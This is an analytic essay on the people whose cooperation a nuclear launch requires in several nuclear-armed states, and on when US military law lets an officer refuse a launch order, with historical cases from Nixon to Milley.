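According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia's General Staff can launch in two ways. It can send the codes to the commanders of individual weapons, who then carry out the launch, much as in the United States. Or it can bypass the missile crews and launch land-based missiles remotely from command centres near Moscow, at Chekhov, at Penza and elsewhere. Enough refusals in the American missile fields could stop a launch, but if the General Staff can launch remotely, Russia's land-based missiles might still be launched even if every missile crew refused. Submarines and bombers would still need their crews.

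This description is also old. According to Leonid Ryabikhin, writing for the Nautilus Institute, a new national defence command centre with its own section for strategic nuclear forces replaced the General Staff's former headquarters in December 2014. Russia probably kept the ability to launch remotely after the move, but outsiders have no direct evidence either way.

Using Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons would involve more people. Ven Bruusgaard notes that they are kept in central storage and that Western intelligence watches for any movement of them. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which handles warheads and answers directly to the minister, would have to release them. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether it needs a separate order to do so. A Russian president who wanted to use such a weapon in a regional war would therefore depend on storage staff and transport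 units as well as the people who fire it. The preparations would probably take long enough for others to object.

### Perimeter

Perimeter (also spelled Perimetr) is a Soviet-built backup system for ordering a nuclear launch if the country's leaders are dead or out of contact during a war. It includes command rockets that fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, transmitting the launch order and the unlocking codes. Missiles in silos can launch on this signal without any action by their crews.

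Perimeter, which is often compared to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, has to be switched on by somebody and keeps a person in the decision loop, according to *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019). *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a procedure in which officers at a command centre can launch with their own codes only if the president has already given permission for this kind of retaliation, the equipment confirms that they have lost contact with the president, and sensors record nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Soviet designers considered a version that would have fired the command rockets automatically unless somebody stopped it in time, but rejected it because of the danger that nobody would be able to.

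A president who is alive and in contact with the forces could not meet these conditions, and so could not use Perimeter to get around a defence minister who refused to join in a first strike. Perimeter matters more to whether the crews could refuse. Q107 presents remote launch as a function of Perimeter, whereas the Federation of American Scientists says the General Staff can do it from its ordinary command centres. If only Perimeter can bypass the crews, a first strike would still require their participation and they could refuse, but if the General Staff can bypass them at any time, they might never get the chance to refuse.

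The officers who operate Perimeter would find it hard to refuse to launch. They would know that nuclear weapons had exploded in Russia and that their president had approved retaliation in advance, and they would have no superiors left to consult.

### Britain and France

British official texts state that only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Two senior Cabinet Office officials, one civilian and one military, help authenticate the order, which goes to a naval operations room at Northwood, outside London. Two people check the order there and at each later stage. On the submarine, the executive officer and the weapons officer check it again, and the captain and the executive officer open the safe that holds the codes and the firing trigger.

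The historian Peter Hennessy thought that a second official, the chief of the defence staff, had to agree and add his own codes. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that Hennessy was probably mistaken, and former officials they consulted vigorously dispute his claim.

The submarine's crew may be a stronger check than anyone in London. All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, and Britain normally keeps only one boat on patrol. According to Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Britain declined an American offer of permissive action links because it trusted the professionalism of its forces. The defence ministry says such locks are unnecessary on a submarine because several people have to act together. A captain who refused with the other officers' support could therefore stop the only British weapons ready to fire. But those officers would know as little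 about the reasons for the order as an American crew would.

Britain also plans for the loss of the prime minister. A prime minister can secretly name up to three deputies with authority to order a launch. If they are gone too, each submarine commander relies on a "letter of last resort". Since 1972 every prime minister has written four of these letters, one for each boat. The options officials have offered include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under allied command and leaving the choice to the commander. If the letter leaves the choice open, the commander has to decide alone whether to fire.

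The French president can order nuclear use without consulting anyone. Several officials then check the order. Witnesses have suggested that the general who heads the president's personal military staff authenticates it by entering his own code. The chief of the defence staff makes sure that the forces carry out the order the president gave. France has a separate "security chain", which in most cases involves a special unit of the Gendarmerie, a police force with military status. The unit reports to the defence minister's personal office and verifies that the order is legitimate and that the forces follow it exactly.

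These arrangements create more points where someone could refuse to cooperate, and the general's code seems to be the most important. But the whole system checks whether an order matches the president's wishes, and the security chain exists to prevent officers from blocking a genuine order, even a reckless one.

### China and North Korea

China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party leader normally chairs. The commission chosen in 2017 had seven members, and Xi Jinping was the only civilian. He has since purged several generals from it. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the decision would probably be Xi's alone, though he might at least consult the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, as a formality. One scholar they cite says that the Standing Committee is supposed to approve nuclear use in principle. Nobody outside China knows whether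 Xi would need a vote of the commission or the Standing Committee.

China's lower levels of command have had more physical control than those in the United States. John Lewis and Xue Litai wrote in 2008 that a launch would abort automatically if any step broke the verification rules, and that several steps needed at least two officers. China has also traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles. Arceneaux describes a political commissar at the storage sites who releases warheads only when leaders of the commission and the Politburo direct it. The analyst Gregory Kulacki believes that the leadership sends separate orders to the warhead and missile units. If so, either unit could stop a launch by refusing to comply.

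This protection has limits. The Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, practises "skip echelon" command, in which headquarters bypasses intermediate commanders and gives orders directly to launch units. A base commander who would object might never receive the order. A submarine on patrol has to carry its missiles with the warheads already fitted, so no one at a storage site takes part in the launch.

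North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un, as president of the State Affairs Commission, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. A command organisation assists him, but he appoints its members. Senior officers might join a discussion about using the weapons. Arceneaux reports that a party military committee keeps the warheads until Kim releases them, but Arceneaux found no evidence of use-control locks.

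The law also requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could mean that a machine would launch the strike or that commanders have standing orders to do so, or the threat could be a bluff. Lewis and Tertrais had already suggested in 2019 that fear of an American strike on its leaders might have led North Korea to adopt a similar arrangement. If commanders have standing orders, a false report of Kim's death could trigger a launch that he never wanted. The last safeguard would be a commander who doubted the report, but he might have lost contact with the people who could tell him whether it was true.

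### India, Pakistan and Israel

In India, only the Political Council, a group of senior ministers under the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. But under the armed forces' 2017 joint doctrine, the final decision "rests solely with the prime minister". The national security adviser, whom the prime minister appoints, connects the council to the Strategic Forces Command. The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks that in practice the prime minister may be unable to release weapons without the adviser. A former head of the command has said that releasing weapons takes two people at every level.

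India may also have lost an important check. Civilian scientists in the atomic energy department and the defence research organisation used to keep the warheads until an order came. The 2017 doctrine puts all warheads and delivery systems under the Strategic Forces Command. If this is done in practice, the government no longer needs the scientists' cooperation to launch.

Pakistan comes closest to deciding by committee. In 2019 its National Command Authority had nine members: the prime minister, four other ministers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the army, navy and air force. The authority affirmed a principle of unanimity in 2003, but General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its secretariat, was later reported as saying that a majority would be enough if consensus was impossible.

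Whether the committee decides by unanimity or by majority matters more than its size. Suppose the prime minister wants to strike and each of the other eight members independently has a 10% chance of voting against. Under unanimity, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them blocks the strike. Under majority rule, five of the eight would have to vote against, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. If each member instead has a 50% chance of voting against, the chance of blocking the strike is over 99% under unanimity and 36% under majority rule.

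Lewis and Tertrais list five civilians and four officers on Pakistan's committee for nuclear use, plus the head of the secretariat, who was no longer a full member. This does not support their suggestion that the armed forces could control the decision through a majority on the committee. The army's advantage is its political power, which does not depend on votes. That power grew in November 2025, when parliament passed the 27th Amendment to the constitution. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the army chief in charge of all the armed forces, and created a commander for strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation.

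Lower in the chain of command, Pakistan divides the code that enables a weapon between three people, according to a former official. But a 2010 law allows the prime minister, after consulting the National Command Authority, to delegate powers to two senior officers, who may pass them to "any employee".

Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so the evidence is thinnest there. Arrangements dating from 1967 seem to have required at least one authority besides the prime minister, probably the defence minister. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that the army chief also had to agree, and later the head of the air force. Lewis and Tertrais could not tell whether the second person truly authorises the launch or only authenticates the order. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence minister, as Benjamin Netanyahu was doing when they wrote. A rule that requires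 both offices to agree would then require only one person's agreement, unless Israel has a provision for this case.

### Who can dismiss the people who must agree?

Lewis and Tertrais expect the decision to be more collective in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, which they class as parliamentary systems, than in the United States, Russia or France. For Britain and India, this expectation rests mostly on political habit, because official texts in both countries give the prime minister the last word. Habit may still matter, since ministers who expect a meeting would notice if nobody called one. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries see collective systems as less credible, which weakens the argument that requiring a second person's consent would undermine deterrence.

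The leader usually chooses the people whose consent might be needed. In November 2024, Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, during a war. But ministers in a parliamentary system can sometimes bring down the prime minister, and Pakistan's generals have removed several governments. Russian ministers cannot remove their president.

| State | Whose consent is needed | Who appoints and can dismiss them | Can an order bypass lower levels? |
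|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President; perhaps also the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff or both | President | Reportedly yes for land-based missiles, but not for submarines or bombers |
| Britain | Prime minister | Nobody else's consent is needed; party or parliament can remove the prime minister | No known way round the submarine's crew |
| France | President | Nobody else's consent is needed; the president appoints the general who authenticates the order | No known way round bomber or submarine crews |
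| China | Party leader; perhaps also senior party bodies | Party bodies formally, the leader largely in practice | Headquarters can skip middle levels but still needs launch units |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Kim | Unknown; the 2022 law provides for an automatic strike |
| India | Prime minister; perhaps also the national security adviser | Prime minister | Orders probably go straight to the Strategic Forces Command, which still needs its crews |
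| Pakistan | Committee, by consensus or majority | Prime minister formally, but the army has power of its own | The prime minister can delegate powers to officers |
| Israel | Prime minister and probably the defence minister | Prime minister, subject to coalition politics | Unknown |

Formal posts can also be a poor guide to whose approval a launch would need. Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012, while Vladimir Putin was prime minister and had no official part in nuclear decisions. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether Medvedev could have used nuclear weapons without Putin's approval. No law required that approval, but the generals might well have checked with Putin first.

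### When weapons pass to lower commanders

Arceneaux (2019) argues in *Beyond the Rubicon* that every nuclear state has to hand weapons to military operators before it can fire them. He therefore classifies states by when they do this, whereas earlier scholars classified them by whether leaders kept control of the weapons or delegated it. Lower commanders receive usable weapons in peacetime under delegative control, early in a crisis under conditional control, and late in a crisis under assertive control. He attributes a state's choice to the threat from a stronger conventional army, domestic threats to the regime and the independence of the armed forces.

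In his 2023 paper, Arceneaux classifies Russia and North Korea as using conditional control and China as using assertive control. Conditional control gives commanders the ability to fire, but may not give them permission. A commander who has a complete weapon and fears losing it to an enemy attack might use it without permission. An enemy who sees warheads moving might also attack first. Assertive control avoids much of this danger, but it leaves the weapons more vulnerable to a first strike.

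Arceneaux worries about people who could fire. Early delegation also adds people who could refuse, but this does not make up for the danger, because extra people make an order easier to stop only when the leader needs all of them. Suppose that 20 commanders each receive a weapon they can fire alone. If each has an independent 1% chance of firing without an order, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. If the leader gives an unlawful order and needs only one commander to obey, the chance that all 20 refuse is about one in a million, even if each has an independent 50% chance of refusing.

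When warheads are stored apart from missiles, the people who guard the warheads and the people who fire the missiles must both cooperate in a launch. Early delegation removes the guards from the process before anyone orders a launch. The instruction to release the warheads may look like a sensible precaution against attack, so a guard has little reason to refuse it. If an unlawful launch order follows a week later, it will go to the commander who now has the warheads.

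## When does the law let an officer refuse?

American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and a court-martial can punish them for getting either wrong. But an officer who is unsure whether a launch order is lawful is usually safer, legally, obeying it unless it is obviously criminal.

### The duty to obey

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal law of the American armed forces. *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), the Orders Project's handbook for lawyers, sets out the Code's articles on disobedience and their maximum penalties.

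| Article | Offence | Maximum penalty, besides discharge and loss of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Wilfully disobeying a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer | Death in time of war, otherwise five years in prison |
| 91 | For enlisted members and warrant officers, wilfully disobeying a warrant officer, noncommissioned officer or petty officer | Two years |
| 92 | Failing to obey another lawful order | Six months |
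| 92 | Wilful dereliction of duty | Six months, or two years if it causes death or grievous injury |
| 94 | Mutiny, which includes refusing orders together with others in order to override lawful military authority | Death |

*Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024), the U.S. Code's text of Article 90, allows a death sentence only for an offence in time of war. An officer who refused to start a nuclear war in peacetime would face at most five years in prison under that article, but could face execution for refusing during a regional war.

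It is uncertain which article would apply to a launch order. Article 90 covers commands from a superior commissioned officer, and the president is a civilian. Military courts have also held that the superior must be the real source of the order and not a "mere conduit" for somebody else's. The war room is roughly such a conduit, since it passes on the president's order. Prosecutors might therefore have to use Article 92, which carries much lighter penalties, but an officer with a few minutes to decide could hardly count on facing only the lesser charge.

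Officers who try to make a refusal effective run a greater risk of being charged with mutiny. A single missile crew cannot stop a launch, and a war room officer who refuses needs the other command posts to refuse as well. Persuading them would mean refusing "in concert" with others, which is part of the definition of mutiny. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the officers intended to override lawful military authority, and the officers could reply that the order was not lawful. If the court disagreed, they could be sentenced to death, even in peacetime. Colleagues who stood by could also be charged, because Article 94 covers anyone who witnesses a mutiny and doesn't do their utmost to stop it.

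Delaying is legally safer than refusing, but only some orders allow delay. An order requires immediate compliance unless it indicates otherwise, and someone who announces that they will not obey and makes no move to comply has already committed the offence. But if an order leaves the timing open, a reasonable delay is not disobedience. A war room officer who asks the president for more information therefore takes a much smaller legal risk than one who refuses. Missile crews have less room to delay because their message specifies when to launch.

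Courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a subordinate who disobeys one does so at their own "peril", unless the order is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful, and a sincere belief that it was unlawful is no defence. An army could not function if it excused people like Terry Lakin, an army doctor who refused to deploy because he doubted that Barack Obama was born in the United States. But the same rule applies to an officer who has much better grounds for doubt.

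### The duty to refuse

The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* requires service members to refuse an order to violate the laws of war if it is clearly illegal or they know it is illegal. Its examples include firing on shipwrecked people and killing defenceless prisoners. Subordinates do not have to screen orders for "questionable points of legality", and the duty to refuse is weaker when they are not competent to judge whether an order breaks the rules.

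The best-known case is that of William Calley, an army lieutenant convicted by court-martial of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. He said his commander had ordered him to kill everyone there. The appeal court upheld his conviction in 1973 because anyone of ordinary understanding would have known such an order was illegal. Calley could see that the villagers were not resisting. A missile crew could kill thousands of times as many people, but it would see a war plan number and a launch time, which would give it far less reason to know that the order was unlawful.

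Someone who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. According to the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010), the prosecution has to disprove this defence beyond reasonable doubt.

| Type of order | An officer who refuses | An officer who obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Commits an offence, however sincere their doubts | Commits no offence |
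| Unlawful, but not obviously | Commits no offence, if a judge later agrees that the order was unlawful | Has a defence, unless they knew it was unlawful |
| Obviously unlawful | Does what the law requires | Has no defence of having followed orders |

The middle row matters most for a nuclear launch. Suppose that an officer thinks there is a probability p that a court would find the order unlawful, and a smaller probability m that it would also find that the officer knew this or should have known. Refusing leads to punishment with probability 1 − p, and obeying leads to punishment with probability m. If the penalties are equal, refusal is legally safer only when

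1 − p < m

With p = 60% and m = 10%, the officer believes that the order is probably unlawful, but refusing carries a 40% risk of punishment and obeying only 10%. The penalty for obeying would have to be four times as heavy as the penalty for refusing to make the expected penalties equal. The threat of punishment therefore gives an officer with serious doubts more reason to obey than to refuse, although someone who expected a launch to kill millions might not care about being punished.

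### Necessity, distinction and proportionality

Three principles of the law of armed conflict matter most for a nuclear strike. Necessity limits force to what is needed for a legitimate military purpose. Distinction requires an attacker to aim at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack that is likely to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage.

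In the North Korean example, suppose the president chooses a nuclear strike on an underground missile base. The base is a military target, so the strike could satisfy distinction. Necessity is harder to establish, because nobody has attacked and conventional bombs might destroy the base. Proportionality depends on how many civilians live nearby, where the wind would carry the fallout and what destroying the base would achieve. The officer would also have to ask whether the United States may use force at all. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence, but lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state can act first.

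No treaty or court ruling settles the matter for every nuclear strike. Miller's *Presidential Authority for the Use of Nuclear Weapons* summarises a 2019 seminar by two lawyers, Mary DeRosa and Ashley Nicolas. DeRosa cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, which held that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict but did not declare it unlawful in extreme cases of self-defence. The American government has long held that nuclear weapons are not inherently illegal, although a state can use them illegally. Kehler restated that position at the November 2017 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

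At that hearing, Senator Todd Young asked how an officer should decide whether an order met these principles, and whether it would fail only if no reasonable person could call it proportionate. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and thought that senior officers with 30 or 40 years of experience would make the judgement with their legal advisers. Kehler, who had run Strategic Command with lawyers to advise him, could not describe the standard "off the top of my head", so it seems unlikely that a colonel on the night shift would do better.

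### Seven million against 170 million

Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, gave Knight-Boyle an example of how many civilian deaths the law might allow. He said a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones would be proportionate, but somebody would have to demonstrate to a lawyer that it would have that effect.

That is a great deal to demonstrate. Let a be the chance that Russia will launch an attack killing 170 million Americans if the United States holds back, and b the chance that it will do so if the United States strikes first. The expected number of American lives saved is

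(a − b) × 170 million

The strike saves the full 170 million only if Russia is certain to attack otherwise and the strike is certain to prevent it. For the expected lives saved to exceed the 7 million killed, the strike must reduce the risk of a Russian attack by at least about 4.1 percentage points. If it cut the risk from 10% to 2%, it would save 13.6 million American lives on average. But if it provoked retaliation and raised the risk from 10% to 30%, it would kill an average of 34 million more Americans, in addition to the 7 million Russians. These examples show how much the result depends on the risk of attack with and without the strike, but 4.1 points is not a legal threshold, because the law does not reduce proportionality to a count of lives.

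To estimate a, an officer would need to know what the Russian leadership intends. To estimate b, they would need to know how many Russian weapons would survive, including those on submarines, and whether the commanders of those weapons would fire them. They would also need a casualty estimate they trusted and some reason to think a less destructive option wouldn't work as well. Almost all of this would come from the president's own advisers. If the advisers honestly estimated a at 3% and b at 2%, the strike would save 1.7 million American lives on average and kill far more people than it saved. An adviser who wanted to please the president could raise a to 10%, a figure nobody in the war room could check, and the same strike would then look justified.

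Public evidence weighed against the most optimistic estimates of b for North Korea. McKeon cited a 2017 letter from Rear Admiral Michael Dumont, then vice director of the Joint Staff, who wrote that finding and destroying every part of North Korea's nuclear programme would require a ground invasion. If Dumont was right, a nuclear strike alone would probably have left some weapons intact, and the officer could have asked how many people those weapons would kill.

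### Options that lawyers have already approved

Lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an officer who calls one unlawful is disagreeing with both the president and specialists who had months to study it.

But the lawyers can settle only part of the question in advance. They can confirm that a target is military and estimate how many civilians live near it, but they can't know whether a strike will be necessary on the day or what military advantage it will bring. If they approved an option as retaliation for a nuclear attack, and the president chose it when no attack had happened, their approval would be weak evidence that the strike was lawful.

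The officer's best argument would be that the facts differ from those the lawyers assumed. To argue this, the officer would need to know both the assumptions and the facts. The head of Strategic Command or a well-briefed officer in the war room might know both, but the crews would not. In practice, as Knight-Boyle notes, the only legal test an order must pass at the time is scrutiny by officers who are not lawyers. Courts could consider the order only afterwards.

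### How war changes the question

According to DeRosa, a president can retaliate against a nuclear attack without approval from Congress. Answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons is "a little hazier", but self-defence would probably still cover it. DeRosa said the need for approval is clearest when the strike is against a threat that has not yet led to an attack.

McKeon similarly argued to the Senate that starting a conflict with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would be a war in the constitutional sense, which only Congress could authorise. The president could act alone to stop an imminent attack. His clearest example was a group of missiles on launch pads, with good intelligence that North Korea meant to fire them at the United States rather than test them. With weaker evidence, the president would have a weaker case for acting alone.

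If the Constitution lets a president repel attacks but not start wars, a strike out of the blue is unlawful whatever its target, and an officer could object without casualty estimates. In The Cipher Brief, Robert Eatinger, a former CIA lawyer, considered an example much like the North Korean one. He wrote that, on that reading, the president would have no more authority to give the order than "the local grocer". But presidents of both parties have read their powers more broadly, and the courts have not settled the dispute. Eatinger concluded that an officer was unlikely to refuse on this ground.

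Military courts have also avoided the question. Michael New, a soldier, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia and argued that the deployment was illegal. The judge found the order to wear the insignia lawful but declined to rule on the president's decision to send the troops because he regarded it as a political question. Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an officer, avoided service in the 1991 Gulf War, and the appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to consider evidence that the deployment was illegal. It held that the duty to disobey covers only acts so plainly criminal that they leave "no rational doubt". These cases concerned deployments, not mass killing, so a court might treat a nuclear order differently. Even so, a military judge might decline to hear the simplest legal objection to a surprise strike.

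An older case was harder on those who obeyed. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a naval captain named Little pay damages for seizing a Danish ship, even though the president had ordered it, because Congress had implicitly forbidden such seizures. Congress has passed no comparable law on nuclear first use, so an officer who refused a first-use order today would have less legal support than Little would have had if he had refused to seize the ship.

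Most of these objections become weaker once a war has begun. If Congress has declared war, nobody can object that the president still needs its approval. Necessity is easier to argue because an enemy is already killing Americans. The military advantage of a strike may also be much larger than in peacetime, since destroying a command post might save an army. Weaver said that a president could "go pretty far" and still be within the law if the aim was to prevent horrific damage to the United States. The strike would still have to satisfy all three principles, but the president could more easily argue that it did. An officer who wrongly refused would also face the most severe penalty in wartime.

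### What the generals said they would do

The hearing on 14 November 2017 was the first on this subject by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that August. Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he could have disobeyed a president's order for a nuclear first strike if he believed it was disproportionate. Kehler said yes, and agreed that he would have had to make his own judgement even if White House lawyers said the strike was legal.

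Kehler limited this claim in two ways. First, a commander could not treat an order as illegal merely because the president had skipped the usual consultation. Kehler would have had to ask questions and then decide whether the order itself was lawful, so he would have answered an unvetted order by saying he was not ready to proceed. Second, he agreed that a president facing an imminent attack has almost absolute authority, though he could imagine asking for a pause even then to settle a serious question.

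His testimony is good evidence that at least one former commander took the duty to refuse seriously. But he was describing the judgement of a four-star general with his own lawyers. A president might be able to leave that general out of the conversation, and the decision would then fall to someone with less rank and less legal help.

Feaver relied more on the number of people whose questions would slow a president down. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in nuclear command, people matter more than rules, and rules more than equipment. But he expected those people to carry out the order if an attack was under way. He also said that the military presumes orders from competent authority to be legal. That presumption helps a president most at the lower levels, where people have the least information to challenge it.

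McKeon thought a president whose order was refused would repeat it through the defence secretary and then replace whoever resisted. Neither step would make an unlawful order lawful. But the replacement would also start from the presumption that the order was lawful, and would have just seen the last person who objected lose their post. The head of Strategic Command needs Senate confirmation, so appointing a permanent successor would take time, though a deputy could presumably act in the meantime.

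Four days after the hearing, Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, spoke at a security conference in Halifax, Canada. *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (Insinna, 2017) reports that he said he would refuse an illegal launch order, but the words it quotes describe a negotiation. Hyten would tell the president that the order was illegal, the president would ask "What would be legal?", and the two would work out other options. He had already discussed the process with Trump.

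This is probably how most disagreements would go, since a president normally wants a strike that the military will defend. But it depends on the president asking that question. Hyten did not say what he would do if the president repeated the order.

### The 2025 video and the advice to retire

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies released a video telling service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders, without naming a particular order. President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death", but later said he was not threatening to have anyone killed. AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* quotes a defender of the lawmakers, who replied that they were telling troops to follow the law, not to overthrow the government.

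The video stated the rule accurately but left out why it is hard to apply. Courts presume that orders are lawful and may punish someone who guesses wrong. A soldier who took the video as encouragement to refuse any doubtful order would run a serious risk.

The Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, because he is a retired Navy captain and the military code still applies to some retirees. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally censured him and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and two days later a federal judge temporarily blocked Kelly's punishment on free-speech grounds. Despite these setbacks for the government, the case is still a warning to serving officers, who have less freedom to speak than a senator and more to lose.

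The video also prompted General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask his legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, how a commander should respond to an unlawful order, as Bertrand and Cohen report for CNN in *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*. According to Raw Story's account of the CNN report, Widmar said that commanders who were unsure should consult their own lawyers, and that those who concluded the order was unlawful should ask to retire. He advised against resigning in protest, which people might see as a political act, or provoking a fight to get fired.

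The Daily Beast repeats a former senior defence official's objection to this advice, that an officer has every right to say "This is wrong" and shouldn't have to leave quietly. Asking to retire is also impractical in response to a nuclear order, because the request takes far longer to process than a launch order. It doesn't stop the order either, and it may hand the job to somebody who will carry it out. The *Law of War Manual* requires an officer to refuse a clearly illegal order, so an officer who asked to retire but still passed the order on would have failed in that duty.

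Widmar's advice to ask a lawyer also assumes that the lawyer will give an independent answer. According to Lawfare, Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force that February.

### Lawful orders that still look wrong

*Can We Do This?* (Maurer, 2026) examines General Caine's later comments on the legal role of military leaders, in which he distinguished "can we do this?" from "should we do this?". Both questions matter for a nuclear order. A lawyer can advise on whether a strike is legal, but an officer who thinks a lawful strike should not be carried out has no right to refuse it on that ground.

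In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Kurt Shulkitas (2026) argues that military doctrine has a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders, which is that officers must refuse them, but no comparable rule for lawful actions that seem to threaten the constitutional system. His examples include emergency powers that a president uses under a real statute and loyalty tests that look like routine personnel decisions. Each may be legal, but together they weaken the institutions that are supposed to check the president. He does not want officers to refuse such orders, because refusing would put their judgement above the elected government's.

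He proposes a duty of "deliberative friction" instead. An officer with a credible concern would put it in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct. The commander would still decide whether to go ahead, but the record would remain, so someone with a wider view could see whether several small decisions formed a pattern. Federal law already protects officers from reprisals for lawful communications with Congress and inspectors general.

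A memorandum would be useless against a launch order, since the missiles would leave before anyone read it. The procedure could be more useful in the months before an order. If a president rewrote the directive that brings senior advisers into the emergency conference, or replaced experienced war room officers with loyalists, either change might be lawful. An officer who noticed could not refuse to go along with it, but could report it to Congress while there was still time to act.

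## What have people in nuclear chains of command done in past crises?

No one is publicly confirmed to have refused a genuine order from a national leader to use nuclear weapons, but leaders have hardly ever given one. The only nuclear attacks in war were the two on Japan in 1945, and the officers and aircrews who received that order carried it out. In the episodes people usually cite as refusals, someone doubted a warning, queried a strange message or calmed a colleague who had no orders to fire, all of which are easier than defying a president.

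### Two defence secretaries under Nixon

The clearest case of an official resisting a president's order about nuclear forces involved an alert, not a launch. In October 1969 President Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert that included flights by armed B-52 bombers. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made excuses about exercises and readiness and hoped Nixon would forget, according to a news article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016). Nixon persisted, the alert went ahead, and one bomber came dangerously close to an accident.

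Laird's delay gave Nixon time to change his mind, but Nixon didn't. Historians still don't know the purpose of the 1969 nuclear alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes two possible explanations from the government's documentary history. Nixon may have wanted to frighten Moscow into pressuring North Vietnam, or to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China.

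A more famous story concerns James Schlesinger, defence secretary when the Watergate scandal forced Nixon out in August 1974. In the popular version, Schlesinger feared that Nixon was drinking heavily and becoming unstable, so he told the military to bring any emergency order, especially a nuclear one, to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Most historians believe Schlesinger did something of the kind, according to The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* (2017).

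Almost all the evidence for the instruction comes from Schlesinger himself. Newspapers reported it two weeks after Nixon left office, and President Gerald Ford was stunned to learn that Schlesinger had told reporters about it over lunch. Ford called this "inexcusable". The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, quotes Schlesinger's later and narrower wording. He recalled telling the military not to act on any White House order "that came in other than through me". That would cover only orders that bypassed him, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. But Taylor, in a popular history of Nixon's fall, quotes him as telling General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that "every order" from the White House had to come to him at once.

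The press reports of 1974 were also less dramatic than the popular story. According to Time, a Pentagon official told one newspaper that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly to block the "constitutional process", but called the concern "hypothetical". The concern seems to have been more about troops in Washington than about missiles.

Sceptics doubt even the narrow version. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that no document or other official supports it. Brown sent commanders a message on 8 August, the day before Nixon resigned, but it only asked for more vigilance. Two messages sent the next day in Schlesinger's name conveyed Ford's greetings and promised Ford the department's loyalty. The OSD Historical Office's official history, *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, nevertheless accepts that Schlesinger had a scheme to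 have White House orders "vetted and potentially canceled".

Schlesinger probably said something like this to Brown, because he described it within weeks and had little to gain by inventing a story that enraged his new boss. But there is no good evidence that the instruction reached the war room's duty officers, and no order came that would have tested it.

Schlesinger's instruction had limited legal force. He was in the default chain of command, so he could tell commanders to report any order that had bypassed him, but he could not cancel a lawful order from the president. If Nixon had called the war room directly, the officer on duty would have had the secretary's instruction to wait and the president's order to act. The instruction might have given the officer the courage to make a phone call first, but it would not have been a defence for refusing a lawful order.

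### Mattis and Milley

The journalist Bob Woodward wrote that James Mattis, President Trump's first defence secretary, feared a nuclear war with North Korea, slept in gym clothes in case of an emergency call at night, and prayed at the National Cathedral that war could be avoided (reported in Shane, 2024, *Mattis feared Trump would order a surprise nuclear strike, book claims*). If that is accurate, the official best placed to argue with a president thought the danger was real. But this is a journalist's account of private fears, and it involves no launch order or refusal. Mattis seems to have relied on being reachable, which would have helped only if someone called him.

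General Milley gathered senior officers and the war room's watch officer on 8 January 2021 to review the launch procedures, after a call in which Nancy Pelosi asked whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Press accounts collected in the Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* quote him as telling the officers "No matter what you're told, you do the procedure" and "I'm part of that procedure".

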